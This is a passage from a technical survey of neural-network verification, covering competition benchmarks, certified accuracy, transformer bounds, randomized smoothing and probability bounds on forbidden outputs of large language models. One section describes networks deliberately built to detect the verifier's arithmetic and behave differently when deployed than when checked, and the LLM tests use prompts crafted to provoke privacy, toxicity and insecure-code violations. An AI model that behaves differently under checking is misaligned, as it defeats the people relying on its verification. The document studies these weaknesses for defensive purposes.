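| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Networks trained for provability | – | – | 6 min | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs, binarized networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
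| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

(Some of the times are averages over the benchmark.)

The shares depend heavily on how the designers chose the problems. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, they removed images that basic bound propagation can already verify, so the figures describe the harder cases. The VGG-16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values. When only a few pixels can change, nearly every neuron stays in one state, and the network's size mainly affects memory use.

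No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks. Their activations take only the values −1 and 1, so a neuron whose input might be slightly above or below zero could output either one.

The sentence classifiers come closest to language models, but the proof leaves out a large part of the system. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that classifies the list. The input domain is the smallest box that contains the lists for a sentence and its paraphrases. A counterexample is a point in that box and may not correspond to any sentence.

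Much of the effort in the competition goes into proofs. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple runs a gradient search for counterexamples, then tries bound propagation without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner (1,007) but completed only 27% as many proofs (544).

### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

Researchers usually compare attacks with proofs on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Konstantin Kaulen, who designed the competition's benchmark of networks trained for provability, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below adds the images the verifier did not finish to the certified ones, which gives an upper bound on the true robust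 accuracy.

| ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

At ε = 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is nearly six percentage points lower, but it may still be the more robust of the two because the ranges overlap. Only more computing time or a successful attack on the unfinished images could show which is more robust.

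Networks trained without regard to provability do far better under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that a large network kept about 74% accuracy at ε = 8/255 against a standard set of attacks, roughly twice the certified figure of 35.49%. However, a better attack could lower the 74%, because it was observed rather than proved.

The certified network is less robust than the other network appears to be. Even if every unfinished image in the table were robust, it would reach only 36.83%, so loose proofs cannot explain the difference. Its ordinary accuracy is also low, at 57%. Training for provability pushes a network towards functions that a verifier can bound easily, and at this distance those functions are poor classifiers. The drop in performance is smaller at 2/255.

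Certified accuracy is also an average. Each proof covers every point in a box around one image, but the 35.49% is the share of sampled images that were certified, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. It doesn't guarantee the result for a new image, so someone would have to run the verifier on that image too.

### What makes a network hard to prove

The most important factor is the number of undecided neurons, which can be either on or off within the input domain. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark isolates this factor by rewriting networks to have more undecided neurons while computing the same function.

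Suppose a neuron's input y always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always on, and its output is simply y. The following expression gives the same output with two neurons that both switch at y = 2:

ReLU(y − 2) − ReLU(2 − y) + 2

If a later layer subtracts y, the exact result is 0. But at y = 2, any straight line above the first neuron's output is at least 0.5, and any straight line below the second's is at most 0. Bound propagation with one pair of lines per neuron therefore can't prove an upper bound lower than 0.5. The verifier now has to branch, even though the function hasn't changed.

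The branching can still be manageable. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, the search trees ranged from 163 subproblems for one network to 2,535 for another. They found that the bound nearly always improves as the verifier descends a branch, so their method fixes several neurons at once and skips the subproblems in between. This cut the average time by 17% to 30% on five networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. These savings are useful, but a few more undecided neurons can cancel them.

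Depth makes this worse because each layer receives ranges that are already too wide and widens them further. A wider input domain also leaves more neurons undecided. In the CIFAR-10 results, the larger ε still left fewer images unfinished, for two reasons. The networks tested at that distance, 8/255, had been trained for it, which leaves them with fewer undecided neurons. An attack also succeeds on many more images at 8/255, which settles those images quickly.

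### NP-completeness after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. A violation is easy to check because, given a list of which neurons are on, a linear program can determine whether any input produces that pattern and violates the property. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is as hard as any in NP by encoding 3-SAT as a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "a or not b or c", holds.

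With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if that clause fails and 0 otherwise. The sum of one such neuron per clause is zero exactly when the whole formula holds. The construction must also exclude input values such as 0.5. The expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) does this because, for a between 0 and 1, it is zero only at 0 and 1. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark has networks of the same size, with one neuron per clause and two per variable.

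NP-completeness alone doesn't show that verification takes exponential time. To show that, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Because the encoding adds so few neurons, the hypothesis implied that verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

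This changes how to read papers from before that date. For example, Vorobyov and Ilyushin wrote in June 2026, in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, that a verifier which always reaches an answer must use branch and bound with exponential worst-case time. Nobody can now support that claim by citing the hypothesis. Exponential time may still be necessary for networks, but showing this would need a different argument.

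The refutation does not provide a fast verifier. Verification is still NP-complete, and whether P equals NP is still open. The new algorithms solve 3-SAT, and translating a network into 3-SAT means writing out its arithmetic bit by bit. The 118-bus dispatch network has about 10,000 weights. At 100 logic gates per multiplication, the formula would have about a million variables, compared with 150 on/off choices in the original problem. Even if the exponent fell from n, the number of variables, to n/log₂ n, the formula's exponent would be about 50,000, far more than 150.

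Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, which have up to 100 variables, so the worst case has not been the main obstacle in practice. The tools struggle with image networks because each bound takes a long time to compute and is still too loose.

### Spreading a proof over two processors

Memory also limits how large a network can be verified. Verifiers in the CROWN family run on a graphics processor, which has to hold the network's weights and the coefficients of all the bounding lines. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to split this memory load between two processors.

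Tensor parallelism gives each processor half of every matrix and half of the calculation. On the layer just described, it cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. To avoid constant communication between processors, the program uses interval arithmetic for neurons inside the split layers. With one split pair of layers, the bounds matched those from a single processor almost exactly. With two pairs, they were off by up to 5.6, and with three, by up to 792. All the bounds were still sound, but one that is 792 too high is unlikely to prove anything.

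The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage. Each processor keeps half the weights and assembles a full matrix just before using it. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks. With this method, Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 residual networks.

During branch and bound, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes of the bounding lines, which the verifier stores separately for each neuron. Splitting the weights reduces neither this memory nor the number of cases. The researchers traced an apparent 27-fold advantage in an early comparison to the two versions having processed different workloads. Doubling the hardware can at most double the size of network that fits in memory, and a larger network usually has more undecided neurons.

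### Attention, products and softmax

Transformers use operations that ReLU networks don't. For each pair of tokens, an attention head multiplies a query vector by a key vector to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. The queries, keys, weights and values all depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound products of varying quantities twice in each layer, with an exponential function in between.

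Because softmax exponentiates attention scores, loose bounds on the scores can leave the attention weights almost unconstrained. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with equal scores. If each score is certain to within 0.1, the first token's weight lies between 0.45 and 0.55. If each is certain only to within 1, the weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If each is certain only to within 3, the weight can be anything from 0.002 to 0.998, so the verifier can no longer determine which token the head attends to, and this uncertainty carries into the next layer.

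*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recovers some precision by using the fact that the attention weights add up to 1. In one of its examples, three weights lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. From these ranges alone, the first two could both be 0.5, so the verifier can't prove that the first token gets the most attention. But the lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

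Their method also keeps the product of queries and keys as an exact polynomial where it can. They tested it on small transformers, allowing every number in the input to change by up to 0.01:

| Parameters | Width of the certified output range | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 2.0 | 0.4 s |
| 4,500 | 12.8 | 0.7 s |
| 17,000 | 9.5 | 1.0 s |
| 67,000 | 105.9 | 1.8 s |
| 265,000 | 233 | 54 s |

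The computation takes only 54 seconds, but the ranges become too wide to use. For the largest model, the width is 233, about a fifth of the 1,142 that interval arithmetic gives. Allowing changes ten times as large raised the width only from 233.1 to 234.3. Since the width hardly depends on the size of the input domain, nearly all of it is almost certainly relaxation gap. It probably comes from layer normalization, which rescales each vector and so limits its entries whatever the input.

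Some properties of single heads are much easier to prove, such as which token gets the most attention, because the verifier only has to compare scores and can skip the softmax. Earlier work had observed GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on individual inputs and classed two heads in its first layer as attending to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences. For changes of up to 0.0005, they certified one head's behaviour in every sentence but the other's in only one.

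They also report results for GPT-2's complete output, though these are not strict proofs. They say the most likely next token provably stays the same in 98% of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.0005, and in 40% for changes of up to 0.002. The method approximates the network by a linear function, estimates the remaining error from sampled points and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With an earlier factor of 1.5, it certified two cases in which an attack then changed the token. The researchers raised the factor to 2.0, and their attacks found no more failures.

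Zhang and colleagues argue that a strict bound on the error is always available as a fallback, but its existence doesn't make a certificate obtained with an estimate of the error sound. On a four-layer test model, the strict bound was at least 75 times as large as the estimate. The domains are also tiny. A change of 0.002 is about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so none of these certificates covers replacing a single word.

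### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

A whole-domain claim about a language model would have to cover every possible text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only run the model, without looking inside, may have to try every string in the domain. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. A proof has to use the model's internal structure to avoid trying them all.

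*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists. Running a model on every list gives its exact accuracy, but lists of ten numbers would require about 10¹⁸ runs.

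Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights carry out its task, can lead to a shorter proof. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies what it attends to. The proof therefore only needs to cover each combination of the largest number in the list, the number in the last position (which supplies the query) and the strongest competitor, with worst-case assumptions about everything else. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations, however long the list is. Any combination that fails the check counts as an error, so the result is a lower limit on average accuracy over the whole domain.

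Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter limits. The main difficulty was noise, meaning small irregularities in the weight matrices that follow no pattern. A short proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst direction.

Doing the same for a language model requires an accurate account of how it works. Researchers usually get one from a stand-in such as a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the model's internal vectors from a few features that people can interpret. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds the difference between such stand-ins and GPT-2. It proves that for a typical sentence, the autoencoder's error in the second layer stays below 1 in every coordinate. The bounds were much higher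 in later layers, but the errors found by attack rose too, so loose verification can't be the whole explanation.

Training the stand-in against its own certified bound lowered that bound by about 90% in one layer, much as it did for the power-grid networks. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the top 20 for every input in the domain. This may be partly due to the model itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next token 21% of the time.

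Ladner and Althoff verified each layer separately because verifiers can't yet propagate a set of inputs through all of GPT-2. For each layer, they built a domain around the internal vectors that perturbed inputs produced at that layer. The certificates don't cover a paraphrase whose internal vectors fall outside these domains, so they can't yet be combined into one statement about the whole model.

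### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoid the network's internals altogether in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Suppose this label has a probability of at least p, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. The smoothed classifier then keeps its label for every change whose total length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is less than

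r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that moving the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and most of the shifted cloud overlaps the old one. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. After a shift of 0.5, the label's probability is still at least Φ(2.33 − 1), or about 91%, whatever the network does.

The formula doesn't depend on the network, so it applies to networks of any size or type. Cohen and colleagues used a standard 50-layer network on full-sized ImageNet photographs and certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5.

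The certainty is lower because p has to be estimated by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises only to about 1.9. Up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each decision and is less accurate because it sees noisy images.

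A radius of 0.5 can't be compared directly with ε = 2/255, because the radius limits the total length of the change and ε limits the change to each pixel value. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 pixel values. If all of them change equally, a total length of 0.5 allows each to move by only a third of one brightness step. Smoothing protects much better against changes to a few pixels. It also suits images better than power grids, where an operator needs a bound over the whole range of loads and not just near one point.

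### When the verifier is wrong

All the other certificates in this section assume that the verifier is sound. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one, and eight of the 13 tools had at least one wrong answer. The winner had one, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, and a bug of that kind accounts for many of the last-placed tool's 955 errors. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers, although its developers had an AI model write it in two months.

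Showing that a reported proof is false requires a counterexample, and for a hard problem nobody may have one. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the next best tool reported 123. But the designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems, so its transformer result needs independent confirmation. SoundnessBench makes false proofs easier to detect by including hidden counterexamples that gradient searches rarely find, and the winner's single error occurred on that benchmark.

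Rounding is a subtler source of error. A proof usually treats the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but gives 1 if the subtraction is done first. Earlier verification competitions allowed counterexamples a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both counted as correct. In 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* tightened the rules and fixed one software version as the reference for checking, though the organizers acknowledge that its calculations are also rounded.

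In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited such differences by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently when deployed than in the verifier's calculation. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Some of those verifiers account for their own rounding errors, but that only guarantees a bound on the network computed in exact arithmetic, not on the deployed program.

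An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a trap by accident, and rounding normally changes a score by far less than the margin of a proof. The danger is greater when the network's supplier has a reason to cheat, or when a certified bound only just meets its limit. Leaving a margin helps only in the second case. If the aircraft uses the same software and hardware as the verifier, Bak and Tran's method for collision avoidance handles both cases, because it runs the actual network on every possible rounded input. An image classifier that takes 3,072 pixel values has far too many possible inputs to check this way.

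## Large language models: bounding the chance of a forbidden output

Verifiers that work from a transformer's weights have so far handled only small models or tiny changes to the input. For language models with billions of parameters, researchers instead fix a prompt or a distribution of prompts and prove a bound on the probability that the model's response breaks a stated rule.

### What carries over from the power grid

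A certificate for a dispatch network requires a bounded input domain, a measurable violation, a sound computation, and a bound tight enough to act on. All four requirements change for a language model.

The input domain for a power grid is a box with a range for each load. Bound propagation works on this box because a load can take any value in its range, such as 70 MW in a range of 60 to 80. A prompt is instead a list of tokens (words or parts of words) with no natural maximum length, and each token comes from a vocabulary that typically has around 150,000 entries. There is no token between "north" and "south", and a box around the vectors that represent them in the model contains almost only points that match no text. Certificates for large models therefore cover one prompt or a specified distribution of prompts, and none yet covers every prompt.

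Engineers measure an overload in megawatts, but there is no agreed formula for harm, so researchers use an oracle, a program that reads a response and accepts or rejects it. The oracle might be a list of forbidden strings, a code scanner or a trained classifier. The proof applies only to the oracle's verdict, so it doesn't cover an insult that a toxicity classifier misses. Because the verdict is only yes or no, a language-model certificate limits how often violations happen but not how large they are. A dispatch certificate limits their size but not their frequency.

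Frequency matters here because the output is random. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, the software draws one, and the process repeats until it draws an end marker. One prompt therefore has an enormous number of possible responses, and the quantity to bound is the total probability of those the oracle rejects. (If the software always picks the most likely token, there is only one response, and a single run settles the question.)

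Fixing the prompt makes a sound computation easier in one respect, because the verifier can run the real network on exact inputs and doesn't have to relax any neurons or attention heads. The uncertainty comes from the responses it has not examined, so the bound tightens as their total probability shrinks.

Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, pose the same difficulty as the collision-avoidance networks, because each step changes the next input. A certificate for one prompt therefore covers only the first step. If a proof limited the chance of a violation to 0.1% for every prompt an agent could encounter, the chance of any violation over 100 steps would be at most 10%.

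### BEAVER: exploring the most likely responses first

In *BEAVER*, posted in December 2025 and since revised, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues present a verifier of the same name for a single prompt. An operator can block violations by checking every response before releasing it, but anyone who downloads the model's weights can remove that check, so the verifier certifies the model itself.

BEAVER builds a tree of partial responses. The probability of reaching a branch is the product of the token probabilities along it. At each step, the program takes the most probable unresolved branch. If the response is complete, it asks the oracle for a verdict. If not, it runs the network once and adds a branch for each possible next token. The probabilities at the ends of the branches always add up to 1, and each end is accepted, rejected or unresolved. Therefore

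rejected ≤ chance of a violation ≤ rejected + unresolved

Suppose a model has only three tokens, a, b and an end marker, and the oracle rejects any response that contains b.

| Step | Branch | Probability | Action | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | expand: a 0.70, end 0.20, b 0.10 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | a | 0.70 | expand: a-end 0.49, aa 0.14, ab 0.07 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | a-end | 0.49 | accept | 0 to 0.51 |
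| 4 | end | 0.20 | accept | 0 to 0.31 |
| 5 | aa | 0.14 | expand: aa-end 0.07, aab 0.042, aaa 0.028 | 0 to 0.31 |
| 6 | b | 0.10 | expand: b-end 0.08, ba 0.01, bb 0.01 | 0 to 0.31 |
| 7 | b-end | 0.08 | reject | 0.08 to 0.31 |

The program stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above the user's chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.07, it stops here after four runs of the network. The chance of a violation is between 8% and 31%, and the 23-percentage-point gap is the total probability of the unresolved branches.

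In this example, no continuation can remove a b, so the program can reject a branch at the first b without expanding it. This saves one run and raises the lower limit to 21.2%. The upper limit stays at 31% because only complete, accepted responses can lower it.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier of this kind can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs than BEAVER. Any such verifier has to expand every partial response whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. But a rule that favoured branches near known violations settled 10 to 21 more of 300 coding prompts than BEAVER did, using about 30% more runs.

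### Five models and three tasks

The tests used five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and an oracle for each of three tasks:

- For privacy, the oracle rejects a response that contains any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of company emails.
- For toxicity, it rejects a response if a classifier gives any part of it, read from the start, a toxicity score of at least 0.5.
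- For code, it rejects a completion that matches any of a scanner's 64 rules for insecure C and C++.

Each task had 300 prompts, all with instructions that encouraged violations, so the rates apply to hostile conditions and not everyday use. The percentages in the table are average lower and upper limits on the chance of a violation. For code, the table gives the number of prompts for which BEAVER proved the chance was above 10%, proved it was at most 10%, or could prove neither.

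| Model | Privacy | Toxicity | Code: above / at most 10% / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3–48.7% | 9.2–31.6% | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.4–47.3% | 68.3–96.9% | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.7–53.0% | 60.6–99.6% | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.4–53.4% | 21.4–43.4% | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.7–49.0% | 76.3–97.8% | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The privacy bounds are tight because an email address is short and the model gives only a few candidates a high probability. BEAVER needed an average of 19 runs per prompt. Free text can continue in many more ways, so the toxicity bounds are much wider, but they are still narrow enough to rank some models. Qwen3-4B's average is at most 31.6% and Gemma's is at least 68.3%, so Qwen3-4B is less toxic on these prompts according to this oracle. The ranges for the two Qwen3 models overlap, so the bounds don't show which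 of them is less toxic.

Sampling can also give a sound bound if the program adds up the probabilities of all the distinct responses it has drawn. But it often draws a likely response again, which adds nothing to the total, and it has to generate every token each time. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts to be over the 10% threshold as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the runs. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the two longer tasks.

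### How tight the bounds can get

Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen3-4B with different tolerances:

| Task | Tolerance | Unresolved probability | Undecided prompts | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1% | 39% | 176 | 219 |
| Code | 0.1% | 25% | 143 | 1,161 |
| Code | 0.01% | 15% | 99 | 6,126 |
| Toxicity | 1% | 27% | 118 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 0.1% | 22% | 103 | 561 |
| Toxicity | 0.01% | 18% | 95 | 4,068 |

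On the toxicity task, each tenfold cut in the tolerance took about seven times as many runs and removed about a fifth of the unresolved probability. If that pattern continued, reducing the unresolved probability to 1% would take about 13 more cuts and 10¹¹ times as much computing. The pattern may not hold that far, but a certified limit of one in a million looks out of reach for varied text. BEAVER also drops the least likely tokens to save memory and counts their probability as unresolved. In the main tests, the dropped tokens accounted for about 2% on the code and toxicity tasks, so the average upper limit could not have fallen below that even if the models had never broken a rule.

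Safe behaviour can be especially hard to certify. In a separate test, a reasoning model decided to refuse a toxic request in 301 of its sampled chains of reasoning, but BEAVER could prove the answer safe for only one of them. A refusal can be worded in many ways, and most of the wordings had probabilities below the tolerance. A model that always refused in the same words would be much easier to certify but no safer, so a loose bound is again weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

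The same test shows why a proof about one step may not cover the next. In 80 of the 164 chains where the model drafted code that passed the scanner, the final answer had more than a 10% chance of failing it. In the cases Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line. Each of these certificates covers one prompt with one chain, so a new chain for the same prompt needs a new proof.

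The guarantees assume that the software samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, a setting called temperature 1. They cover only the first 16 tokens of a response for the privacy task and the first 32 for the other tasks. A response that reaches the limit counts as complete, so violations after that point don't count. The proof also treats the computed probabilities as exact, although they varied slightly from run to run.

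### A lower limit for very rare responses

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) look for harmful responses too rare for sampling to find. Their certificate also covers one prompt, but it gives only a lower bound on the chance of harm. They assume a maximum response length, access to the model's token probabilities, and an oracle that classifies every continuation of a harmful partial response as harmful too.

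Under these assumptions, the probabilities of any separate harmful branches add up to a valid lower limit, however the program found them. The search can therefore use a heuristic that has no guarantee, because a poor heuristic lowers the limit without making it false. The search prioritizes likely partial responses whose internal vectors resemble those of known harmful responses.

The tests allowed 1,000 generated tokens per setting and responses of up to 128 tokens. For one prompt to Phi-4 at temperature 1, random sampling found no harmful response and gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 26% for the probability of one. The search proved that this probability was at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. For a prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, the sampling interval was 0 to 5.2%, and the proved lower limit was 4.3 × 10⁻⁷. The upper end of that interval is about 120,000 times the proved lower limit.

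A lower limit above zero is unsurprising in itself, because a language model gives every token some probability. These tests kept only the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step, but that still leaves a vast number of possible responses. If 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ were the true chance, someone would have to submit the prompt about 44 trillion times to expect one harmful response. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful examples that the model cannot be certified for safety, but this follows only if the acceptable risk is zero. An operator who accepts one violation in a million can't tell from either result whether the model is good enough.

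The limits also don't reliably show which settings are safer. On another prompt, the lower limit was 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ at temperature 0.4 and 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ at temperature 1. The search probably found less of the harmful probability at the higher temperature because that probability is spread over more branches. In three of the four tests, the oracle only checked for listed words. It flagged a response that warned the user against breaking the law and then named a common networking package.

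Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two methods on 200 combinations of model and prompt, using their own implementation of the search. With similar budgets, BEAVER proved a violation chance above 10% in 92 cases and the search in 51. The comparison gives BEAVER an advantage, because Nazeri and colleagues designed the search for much smaller probabilities. But the search can never prove that a prompt is safe, for the same reason that the search on line-switching networks could not.

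### From one prompt to a distribution

A certificate for one prompt doesn't apply if the user changes a word. To cover more prompts, a tester can define a distribution of prompts, sample from it and calculate a confidence interval for the rate of violations. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing such distributions. The tester represents possible scenarios as a graph, and the program turns a random part of it into a prompt.

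The interval is valid only if the samples are independent and come from the same distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require that the tools in the test, including the judge that evaluates the responses, keep no memory between samples and don't change during the test. The test would violate this requirement if a provider updated the judge model halfway through.

Having many steps is less of a problem for this method, because a whole conversation can count as one sample. One Lumos program links questions with similar meanings in a graph, follows a random path through three of them, and records a success only if all three answers are safe. In another version, each new question depends on the model's previous answer. This doesn't affect the interval, because separate conversations remain independent.

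Chaudhary and colleagues also tested two models that answer questions about images, using simulated driving scenes. When asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL answered correctly in 78–88% of scenes with clear weather but only 3–10% of scenes with heavy rain. Each range is a 95% confidence interval from 200 scenes. The road was always clear, so a model that always said yes would have had a perfect score. In their example of a wrong answer, the model was too cautious, though they call the wrong answers unsafe. The braking results are more worrying. In clear weather, the other model, Llava, was right only 19–30% of the time about whether the car needed to stop, and in one scene it advised driving on towards a barrier.

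These certificates cover the distribution of scenes that the program generates. With 200 samples, they can reveal frequent failures but can't rule out rare ones, since the failure rate could have been as high as 1.8% even if all 200 answers had been right. Adaptive search finds failures that fixed test sets miss, and a low failure rate over a fixed distribution doesn't limit what such a search might find.

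Wadhwa and colleagues combined sampling with verification by treating their 300 verified prompts per task as a random sample from a larger set. With 95% confidence, Qwen3-4B has more than a 10% chance of a toxic response on at least 14% of the prompts in that larger set. Their upper figure of 23% limits only the share of prompts that BEAVER would prove to be above that 10% threshold, because they count undecided prompts as not risky. Counting the 104 undecided prompts as risky gives a valid upper limit of about 58% on the true share.

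Chaudhary and colleagues ran BEAVER inside Lumos on ten distributions of privacy prompts, with 50 prompts from each. On average, the chance of revealing an email address was between 24% and 48% for Qwen3-4B, and between 10% and 61% for Llama 3.2 3B. When they instead drew one response per prompt, the interval was only 1% to 6% for both models. They attribute the difference to the settings. The single responses came from each model's default way of choosing tokens, while BEAVER covered everything the model could generate. Both results can be correct, so a certificate has to specify the sampling settings as well as the prompts. (The BEAVER figures average ten separate 95% intervals, so they are not themselves a 95% interval.)

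### Every prompt up to a given length

Trying every prompt up to some maximum length is infeasible, as the previous section showed. A verifier that can only run the model can't safely skip any prompt, because another model could behave identically on every prompt it checked but break the rule on one it skipped.

In October 2026, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposed replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler model with a more convenient structure. The automaton keeps a short list of numbers as its state and multiplies that list by a fixed matrix for each token.

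Take an automaton with a single state. At each step it produces a with probability 0.5, b with probability 0.1, or stops with probability 0.4. The probability of a response without b is

0.4 + 0.5·0.4 + 0.5²·0.4 + … = 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8

The chance of a violation is exactly 20%. The calculation covers responses of any length and leaves no probability unaccounted for. To cover a set of prompts, a verifier could combine the automaton with a second one that recognizes those prompts.

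The difficulty is converting a transformer into an automaton. The proposal covers a model with one attention layer. It first rewrites attention as a calculation that processes one token at a time and updates running totals. The formulas as written divide by the total attention weight twice, but this is easy to fix. The method then fills in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each cell holds the model's output for the two joined together. If a few basic patterns can reproduce the whole table, a small automaton can reproduce the model.

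For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, with beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, the table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ cells. No one has yet run the method on a real transformer, so it has certified nothing. Even if the conversion succeeded, the automaton would usually only approximate the transformer. If its probabilities could be wrong by 0.001, it could miss a forbidden output whose probability is one in a million.

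The proposal also includes a statistical test of whether a model's outputs match a known automaton. Under the stated guarantee, the test accepts any difference below a chosen limit and rejects any difference above it. This guarantee is too strong because no fixed number of samples can separate a difference just below the limit from one just above it. A working test would need a margin between the two.

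### Estimates that are not certificates

When an output is too rare to find by sampling and its probability is too hard to bound, researchers can still estimate that probability. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often small transformers choose a particular next token when the prompt comes from a given distribution. The models had one, two or four layers and always picked the most likely token, so the only randomness was in the prompt.

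The selected tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and distribution. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have returned an estimate of zero.

Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a single prompt causes the output and has a probability of 10⁻⁶. If the new distribution raises this to 0.1, each draw of that prompt counts as 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵, and the average over many samples is 0.1·10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶, the original probability. But if a second prompt also causes the output and the samples never include it, the estimate is too low, and we can't detect the error from the result.

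Their other approach extrapolates from the model's internal vectors and doesn't need to find a prompt that causes the output. One version splits each vector into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It assumes the two parts are independent. Suppose each part is unusually large once in a thousand prompts, and the output occurs exactly when both are. The method would estimate a rate of one in a million, but the true rate could be anywhere from zero, if the two are never large together, to one in a thousand, if they always are.

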